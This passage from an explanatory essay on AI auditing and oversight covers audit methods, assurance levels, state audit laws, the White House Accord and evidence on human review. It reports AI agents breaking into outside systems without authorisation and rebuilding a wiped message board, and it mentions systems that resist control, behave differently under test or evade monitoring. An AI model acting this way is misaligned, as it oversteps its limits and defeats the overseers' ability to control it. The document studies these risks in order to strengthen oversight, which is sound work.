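5. *Reflection.* She compares the results with the criteria from the scoping stage, works out a plan with the engineers to fix what she found, and writes a report. The firm's managers then decide whether to release the product.

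Suppose that in the testing stage the software shortlists 200 of 1,000 old applications. The auditor takes each of the 200 in turn, adds a two-year career gap, and runs the ranking again with everyone else's CV unchanged. If 60 lose their place, the software is penalising gaps heavily. She should also test a change that ought not to matter, such as a different font. If 4 lose their place because of the font, the software is a little erratic, but that explains only a small part of the 60.

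The result depends on the scoping stage. If the auditor had not thought of carers, she might never have run the test, and her report would have been favourable. This is a reason to let affected people suggest what she should look for.

### Three lines of defence

Large companies often divide their internal checks into three lines of defence, a model promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors. *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applies it to AI developers. At the bank, the modelling team would form the first line, because it builds and runs the loan system and has to control the risks. Risk managers and compliance staff would form the second, setting limits and challenging the modelling team. Internal auditors would form the third. They check whether the other two groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board so that the executives they examine cannot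 suppress the findings.

Raji and colleagues' auditors belong in the third line. They can see almost everything and start before release, when changes are easier to make. But they depend on the company for their jobs, and the board may keep their report private. Internal audit therefore contributes to public accountability mainly when a regulator or an outside auditor can see its results. This approach also assumes a fairly large organisation. In a recruitment firm with twenty employees, the engineer who trained the model may also be the compliance officer.

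### Governance, models and applications

Many products now run on a language model from another company, so auditors have to decide whose work to examine. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) distinguish three kinds of audit in *Auditing Large Language Models*:

- A *governance audit* examines the company that develops the model, including how it manages risk, who is responsible for what, and whether it kept records of the development.
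- A *model audit* examines the model after its initial training and before release, for instance its performance, security and truthfulness.
- An *application audit* examines a product built on the model, both whether it works as its seller intends and how it affects people over time.

If the CV software ran on a language model, an application audit could reveal that it leaves people with career gaps off the shortlist. A model audit might trace this to the language model, which associates gaps with unreliability. Other recruitment products built on the same model would probably have the fault too. A governance audit might find that staff at the model's developer had noticed the problem but lacked the authority to delay the release.

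Mökander and colleagues want each kind of audit to inform the others. Application auditors can use a list of the model's known weaknesses to decide what to test, and the developer's auditors can investigate faults found in finished products. This requires companies to share findings along the supply chain, which they often have commercial reasons to avoid.

### Auditing a whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to reach a judgement about the company as a whole. The auditors would verify the company's claims about safety and security, and would also evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They would cover four categories of risk:

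- *intentional misuse*, such as cyberattacks, fraud or weapons development with the system's help;
- *unintended behaviour*, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files, or a system that resists human control;
- *information security*, including theft of a model's weights or of users' data;
- *emergent social phenomena*, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

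To test this list, Brundage and colleagues compared it with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The list covered all of them except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car crashes, and those that did little harm. The comparison is reassuring about harms that people notice and report, but it cannot show whether the list covers slow or hidden ones. Brundage and colleagues also deliberately left broad social changes out of the proposal, such as people losing skills as they rely on AI.

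An audit that is accurate about one system can still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor may find a public chatbot safe while employees use an internal version with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the tests. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when an agent splits a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. Finally, the public service may be secure while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without safeguards.

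The auditors would look at the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of computing use can reveal a large training run that the company did not disclose. Interviews can show whether staff follow the written procedures and who feels pressure to approve a release.

Governments could do this work themselves, and UK and US government institutes already test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because they doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, and because they don't want one institution to hold all the power to oversee AI.

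### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who has spent three weeks querying a chatbot cannot be as confident as one who has spent two years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels do not rate the company's safety, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

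| Level | Typical access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost | Feasible when (forecast of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, mostly from outside; some internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; the system without its safeguards, samples of training logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
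| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, training data, relevant staff and safety decisions | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and inspections at short notice | That no one has a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

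Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates, and the dates in the last two rows assume heavy investment in research. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

A company might claim that it has trained no powerful model without a safety review. At AAL-1, the auditor relies largely on the company's signed statement. At AAL-2, she reads records of how the company allocated its computing power and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. At AAL-3, she can check every major training run and look for unexplained computing time. At AAL-4, she also tests samples of the hardware for tampering, because a determined company could have falsified the records.

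Sampling explains part of the uncertainty that remains at AAL-2. Suppose the company made 400 release decisions in a year, and the auditor examines 59 of them at random. If staff skipped the required review in 20 cases, the auditor has about a 4% chance of missing them all. If they skipped it once, she has about a 15% chance of finding that case, even though it may be the release that matters most. Neither figure applies if the company picks the 59 cases.

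Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count a review by METR, an independent evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They accept that some professions would not call such limited work an audit. AAL-4 is for situations where the parties deeply distrust each other, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

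Deeper access increases the risk of leaks. To limit that risk, the proposal borrows methods from company takeovers, where a separate team may study a rival's secrets but takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Auditors could also work on the company's premises, or run tests inside a secure computing environment that hides the model from the auditor and the test questions from the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, though only with small systems not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

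### Findings that expire

Because AI products change so often, Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit finding list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them no longer holds.

Suppose an auditor concludes in March that a chatbot cannot carry out a cyberattack, assuming that its filter is on and that it cannot run code. If the company lets it run code in April, the finding lapses, and customers can no longer cite it until the auditor has repeated the tests. The finding would still hold after a change that affects neither assumption, such as a new colour scheme.

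Auditors would return more or less often depending on how fast what they review changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would prompt a separate review. Settings and model behaviour can change daily, so they need automatic monitoring, which at AAL-2 includes checking that the model in use is the one the auditor examined.

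These extra checks would help catch faults that arise between scheduled audits, but someone has to decide whether a change matters. If the company decides, it is again judging its own work. Counting every change would avoid this, but findings may then expire faster than auditors can renew them. The method works best when the auditor names the important settings in advance and can observe them directly.

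### The Illinois law

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the act with the laws of California and New York, which rely on documents that developers write themselves.

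The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. It applies to developers above the same thresholds as in California's law, including annual revenue of more than $500 million, counting affiliates. A company that qualifies later has 90 days before the duty applies. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among those covered. The bank and the CV firm are far outside the law's scope.

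The bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires the company to hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have shown competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may pay for the audit as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. The evidence on who pays auditors bears on whether these rules are enough to keep an auditor independent.

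The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The Act does not set an assurance level or specify whether "materials" include the model itself. An auditor with access to the model, its logs and the staff could approach AAL-2, while one with only documents might not reach AAL-1.

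The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. It must also describe her methods, the information she saw and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must generally describe and justify what it removed. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the company may still withhold the same kinds of detail, so the Act gives them no clear right to see everything the auditor wrote.

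The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company violates the Act if it skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own safety framework. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The larger effect may come from publicity, or from the attorney general using the auditor's findings to open a case.

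The Act also limits what the auditor has to check. She examines compliance with the section on safety frameworks, model reports and truthful statements, but need not check whether the company reported every incident, because that duty is in another section. The company writes its own framework. The Act lists ten subjects it must cover, such as how the company defines dangerous capabilities, but sets no minimum level of safety. An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, she would also compare the framework with the industry's best practice. The audit does not cover dependence on chatbots, because the Act concerns only catastrophic risks.

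### California's auditors

California has started by establishing a framework for third-party AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that the governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires any company to undergo an audit.

Senate Bill 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a category of "independent verification organizations". By 1 January 2028, a state agency must decide how these auditors can apply, what they have to prove and when it will suspend them. The agency must consider their technical expertise, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

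An audit under these standards can affect a later lawsuit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that an early version of the bill would have given companies immunity from civil claims over models that a private body had certified. A victim could have lost her claim because the certifier missed a fault, and companies would have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. In the final law, the audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

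The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone must register before selling or conducting an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the matters under review. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law does not.

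Each audit report must explain the deficiencies found, suggest remedies where appropriate and disclose important gaps in the evidence. A reader can therefore tell a clean result from one based on very little evidence. However, the report goes to the company, and the law does not require publication. Licensed accountants may instead follow their own profession's rules on independence and reporting.

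### A new profession

Critics object that these laws depend on a profession that barely exists. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) expects few auditors to qualify at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may have no experience with formal audits. When the Illinois legislature passed the Act, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that about a year and a half remained to build that expertise.

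Standards are also scarce. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which can guide them in gathering and recording evidence. But there is no equally settled standard for which tests are enough to conclude that a model cannot help build a biological weapon. Two competent auditors could disagree about the same company because they chose different tests. According to Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the register premature for this reason, warning that it would encourage inconsistent audits and create distrust.

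The register does little to prevent this. Auditors have to describe their methods and list their qualifications, but they do not have to pass a test. The state must disclaim any endorsement, yet auditors have to display their registration numbers in advertisements, and customers may well take these numbers as a mark of quality.

Brundage and colleagues propose *accreditation*, in which a body checks auditors' competence before they may work at a given level or in a speciality such as biosafety. Competence is hard to judge before anyone has a long record. An accrediting body could give candidates a model with planted faults and see how many they find. This would measure skill more directly than a list of qualifications, though only for the kinds of fault the examiners thought to plant.

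Accredited auditors can become careless or too friendly with their clients, so Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. California's agency can remove an auditor from the register, but under the law it investigates after someone reports a violation. A company is unlikely to report an audit that was too favourable to it. The auditor's employees might, and the law protects them if they do, but a supervisor that re-examined a random selection of finished audits would not have to wait for a report.

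Another objection is that states will create conflicting schemes. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe an emerging patchwork of state laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* that the laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. That is plausible for safety frameworks and incident reports, but audits have no common standard because only Illinois requires them.

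Using one audit for two states could create conflicts. California will require auditors to keep the documents that support their findings for at least ten years, while Illinois lets developers forbid auditors to keep any materials. A locked archive on the company's premises, under the auditor's control, might satisfy both. California has told its agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable, and Illinois will accept compliance with a federal scheme if the scheme's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent to its own. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord, but the accord is voluntary, so it seems unlikely to qualify by itself.

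## The case for oversight bodies that can stop a system

An auditor who discovers that CV-screening software marks down people with career gaps can report it, but she can do nothing more if the firm's managers read her report and keep selling the software. A specialist who notices that X-ray software has become less accurate is in the same position if the hospital would rather not switch it off. Supporters of oversight bodies conclude that tests, audits and reports do not create accountability unless an identified body can demand answers and halt the system.

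### Auditing as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave an early version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could not judge every operation or lecture, so they often examined the organisation's own controls instead. They might check that a hospital had a procedure for reviewing its surgeons' results without examining the results themselves, so good paperwork could be enough to pass.

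Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. In *decoupling*, an organisation sets up an office to satisfy the auditors while everyone else works as before. A recruitment firm might appoint a fairness officer who files test results that no engineer reads. In *colonisation*, the audit changes the work for the worse, because staff concentrate on whatever the auditors check. The firm's engineers might remove the career-gap penalty only for the kinds of CV in the auditor's test set. Power also noticed that failed audits rarely reduce people's faith in auditing, and that the usual response to a scandal is to call for more of it.

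Power interpreted British institutions and did not measure how often their audits failed, so his book is better evidence of how auditing can become a ritual than of how often it does. A forum that can halt sales makes decoupling riskier for the firm, because its revenue then depends on what is in the fairness officer's file. The threat of a halt does less to prevent colonisation, since engineers who can lose a product over a failed test have even more reason to tune the product to that test.

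### Evaluators and supervisors

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to frontier developers. It defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop or limit what is happening in time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to do so. By this definition, someone who can only warn, audit or publish has no control.

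One of their examples is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during tests, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI then rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped their message board, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting.

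After that summer, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, and compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the promise but think the comparison fails, because an evaluator who works on site and has a right to publish still lacks three features of bank supervision. First, a bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor. Second, the supervisor follows a set sequence of responses, from a question to a warning to an order, so the bank knows the next step in advance. Third, the supervisor can ultimately act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

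They propose an independent team inside each company, paid from a fund to which all the companies contribute. The team would take a concern first to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who does not report to the chief executive would have the power to stop three things:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
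- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment.

In the OpenAI case, such a team could have asked about the traffic in May and ordered the agents offline if no one gave a good answer. This would have helped only if the team had recognised that the traffic was important, which OpenAI's own engineers did not. Staff may also have lacked the authority to act. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

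For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each company only to publish who can stop its work, inside and outside the company, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. To count as an answer, the statement must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything may say so. Binding powers to stop a company's work would come later, first by contract and then by law, because a company facing a costly stop could withdraw from a contract.

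They support the proposal with theories of governance and with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine. They chose these as illustrations, and admit that none of the theories shows the measures would work. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

### Who can stop what

Many bodies supervise AI systems or could do so, but their powers vary widely. The EU entries in the table describe powers under the AI Act, some of which do not yet apply to every system.

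| Body | Mandate | Access to information | Independence from the developer | Power to delay, fine or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | Find and reduce risks in the company's systems | Potentially everything | Low, since the company employs it | Whatever management allows |
| Board committee | Supervise managers | Reports from staff and auditors; can ask for more | Partial; members need not be managers but serve the company | Can press for a delay or withdrawal through the board |
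| EU market surveillance authority | Enforce the rules on high-risk systems | Technical files and training data; source code in some cases | High | Can order correction, withdrawal or recall; fines |
| EU AI Office | Supervise general-purpose models | Documents and its own tests of the model | High | Through the Commission, can restrict or recall a model; fines |
| Government AI institute, as in the UK and US | Test models and do research | Mostly what developers agree to share | High, but needs their cooperation | None of its own |
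| Ombudsman | Investigate complaints, mostly about public bodies | Official files and staff | High | Usually recommendations only |
| Court | Decide cases that others bring | What the parties produce or the court orders them to disclose | High | Orders to stop, damages, some penalties |

The people who know a system best often have little power over it. The safety team at the CV firm could find the career-gap fault in an afternoon but may not be able to delay a release. A court can forbid the firm to sell the software, but only after someone has learned enough to sue. If a rejected applicant complained, an ombudsman could investigate a city council's use of the software, but usually not a private employer's.

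Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority that finds the CV software in breach will be able to give the firm at most 15 working days to correct it. If the firm does not do enough, the authority can restrict the product or take it off the national market, and must tell the Commission and the other member states. But the authority must first suspect a problem. Giving a safety team the right to report directly to the authority would combine the team's knowledge with the authority's power.

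Companies sometimes stop themselves. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September 2026 over safety concerns. By the standard of *Who Can Say No?*, a stop that a company has used counts for more than a written procedure. Outsiders could learn more from OpenAI's decision if they knew who made it and whether that person could have been overruled.

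### The White House Accord

The day after OpenAI's halt, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but their companies did not sign. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Zuckerberg was the accord's main author and had raised the idea at a state dinner the week before.

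Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. *Internal controls* monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
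2. *An internal team* checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. *An independent external auditor or evaluator* assesses whether the controls are working.
4. *An independent committee of the board* receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

This is close to the three lines of defence, with an outside auditor added. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary and, unlike the Illinois audit law, carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

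The original text gave no dates. The administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed on dates with the companies at a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up the company's own model-safety team | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
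| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | End of 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board's independent committee for a compliance review | End of January 2027 |
| Outside auditor finishes the assessment | None set |

The fifth commitment is worded more weakly than the rest. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet. The committee could well meet before any outside assessment exists, and a company could keep every dated promise even if its auditor had not reached a conclusion.

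The administration defends the accord by arguing that companies can govern themselves without rules that would slow growth or help China catch up. Trump praised what he saw as "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Huang said that trust and innovation do not conflict, because safety is how companies earn trust. Zuckerberg presented the accord as a first step that the whole industry could accept, and Amodei, who wants frontier development to slow, also called it "a start". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California who did not sign it, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

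Speed is the accord's clearest advantage. Fierce competitors accepted the same four layers of control within about a week of the state dinner, while the EU spent years preparing rules for high-risk systems and then postponed them. The first layer also covers training, unlike many laws on released products. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the summer's incidents happened during development and testing, before the models had been released. The text also leaves open the possibility that its four steps will become law.

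Critics object that the companies remain in charge of their own supervision. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that they may define its scope and scale. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish anyone. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) calls for binding enforcement or federal oversight to back up the accord. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation, because competition drives companies to make unsafe decisions and the public suffers the consequences. None of the four layers has one company inspecting another, although Trump said that the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026)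 report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable conclusion. It would have kept the same promise as a developer that commissioned a thorough review. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance services and could gain business from stricter requirements, but the accord is short enough that readers can easily check her point.

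The task force gives the accord something like a forum, since it can call the companies in and ask what they have done. If a company missed the December deadline, it might face embarrassment or a less friendly White House. But the task force has no stated right to see an auditor's findings and no power under the accord to halt a model. Under the accord, only the board committee receives every report, and it is part of the company it supervises.

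### The person who reviews each decision

Laws also put an overseer much closer to the system, in the form of a person who reviews its individual outputs. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate to the risk, the reviewer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
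- interpret its output correctly;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's answer;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

A separate article requires deployers to assign this job to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

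An employer that uses the CV software might assign a recruiter to review its rankings. If she checks 200 applications in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. She can move an unfairly ranked applicant up the list, but she may never see enough applications together to notice the career-gap fault, which is a pattern across thousands of them.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies then do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that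 built it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed human review works, and obtain approval through a public process before they use the algorithm.

Experiments since then mostly support his doubts. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations. They varied whether participants saw simulated AI recommendations and which racial group, if any, the recommendations favoured. With no recommendations or unbiased ones, participants chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand increased the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by 13%, but much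 of the bias remained.

Professionals did no better in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also published in 2025. About 1,400 human resources and banking workers in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In interviews, professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

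Plainly wrong answers can also mislead experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. In the main set of 40 images, 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
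| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The study was small, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. In practice, reviewers may be less alert to errors they rarely see.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them produced gains on tasks where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. A reviewer is therefore most useful where she knows something that the system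 does not, such as a candidate's reason for a career gap.

None of these experiments tested everything Article 14 requires, and better training or more time might improve the results. An employer could check by adding known errors to the recruiter's ordinary work. If she catches only 6 out of 20, the employer should not tell a regulator that human review will correct the software's mistakes. The regulator could ask for the results of this test before accepting human review as a safeguard.

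### Capture, delay and excessive caution

Critics of oversight bodies fear that companies will come to control them. A supervisor needs the developer's cooperation to see anything, and often needs the developer's former employees to understand what it sees. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US regulator let Boeing help to check. Two crashes killed 346 people. To limit the danger, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms, pooled funding, a waiting period before supervisors may work for the company, and publication of every restriction on the supervisory team's access. They accept that these measures would reduce the supervisor's dependence and make it more visible, but would not end it.

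An oversight body captured by those it oversees is worse than none if it reassures people who would otherwise have been careful. An independent body may still fail to act. The Swiss financial regulator had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. *Who Can Say No?* therefore proposes that supervisors record their decisions not to intervene, so that others can review those decisions too.

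Oversight may also be too slow to keep up with AI development. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish how long each generation of a model takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it. If a company finishes a new model every four months and its only review team needs six months for each, the first review would end six months after its model was ready, the second eight months after and the third ten months after. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this growing backlog *review debt*. A second team could clear it here, or the company could commit in advance to finishing certain checks before it starts the next training run. Neither of the published times shows that a model is safe, since a long review can still be a bad one.

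In an emergency, a body with the power to stop a system can act much faster than a review, as California's motor vehicle regulator did when it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall past a set level. A similar rule for AI agents might disconnect them whenever they reach an outside system without permission, before anyone has settled the cause. This would work only if the agents could not evade the monitoring.

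Finally, supervisors may stop too many systems. If a supervisor allows a dangerous model and people die, everyone will know who approved it, whereas patients who would have benefited from a medical tool she delayed will probably never hear of her. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare officials who fear blame to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging supervisors by whether a decision was reasonable on the evidence at the time, giving companies a fast right of appeal, and letting only the independent body extend an emergency stop.

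A short pause can be worthwhile even when most warnings are false. Suppose one warning in 20 is right, an unchecked fault does $500 million of harm, and a week's pause costs $10 million and is long enough to check whether the warning is right. Pausing for 20 warnings would cost $200 million and prevent $500 million of harm, though 19 of the pauses would look like mistakes. If each pause lasted two months, the total cost would be well over $1 billion, and it would be better not to pause at all.

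A company also loses more by stopping when its competitors carry on. *Who Can Say No?* therefore proposes that binding stops on training and release take effect only once a set number of companies have signed up. Such a contract does little about a company that refuses to sign, or a signatory that moves its work abroad. Laws can bind companies that haven't agreed to stop, at least within a country's borders.

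## Do tests before release predict what happens in use?

Anyone who has to approve a system before release, whether a licensing authority or a company's safety team, has little to go on except tests. Most of the case for prevention assumes that these tests predict how the system will perform in use. If they do, the power to refuse approval prevents harm. If they are a poor guide to later performance, approval is mostly a formality, and it may make a hospital that uses the system less watchful than it would otherwise have been. A few preventive rules don't depend on prediction, such as a ban on using race as an input to a credit model, which an inspector can check directly.

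A system can pass its tests before release and still fail in use, for three reasons. The testers may have tried too few cases to see a rare failure. They may have used people, data or tasks unlike those in actual use. Or the system may behave differently when it detects a test. Running more tests of the same kind helps only with the first problem.

### Too few cases

Suppose a developer puts a chatbot through 10,000 medical conversations, doctors read them all, and none contains dangerous advice. If the true rate of dangerous advice is *p*, the chance of *n* clean conversations in a row is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The highest rate that the tests leave open, at 95% confidence, is the one at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

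*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

If 10,000 test conversations produce no dangerous advice, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. It may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot establish that. If people have a million such conversations a day, up to 300 of them could contain dangerous advice.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at a million uses |
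|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use. If the developer wrote 100 patients' stories and ran each one 100 times with small changes, it learned mainly how the system handles those 100 stories. In the worst case, all versions of a story succeed or fail together, and the limit rises to about 3 in 100, or 30,000 failures a day.

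Some serious failures are so rare that thousands of tests can miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. The company found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a developer that ran 10,000 such tests would have had about an 80% chance of seeing no such incident. The estimate is rough because all three incidents came from evaluations built by the same partner and involved the same configuration error.

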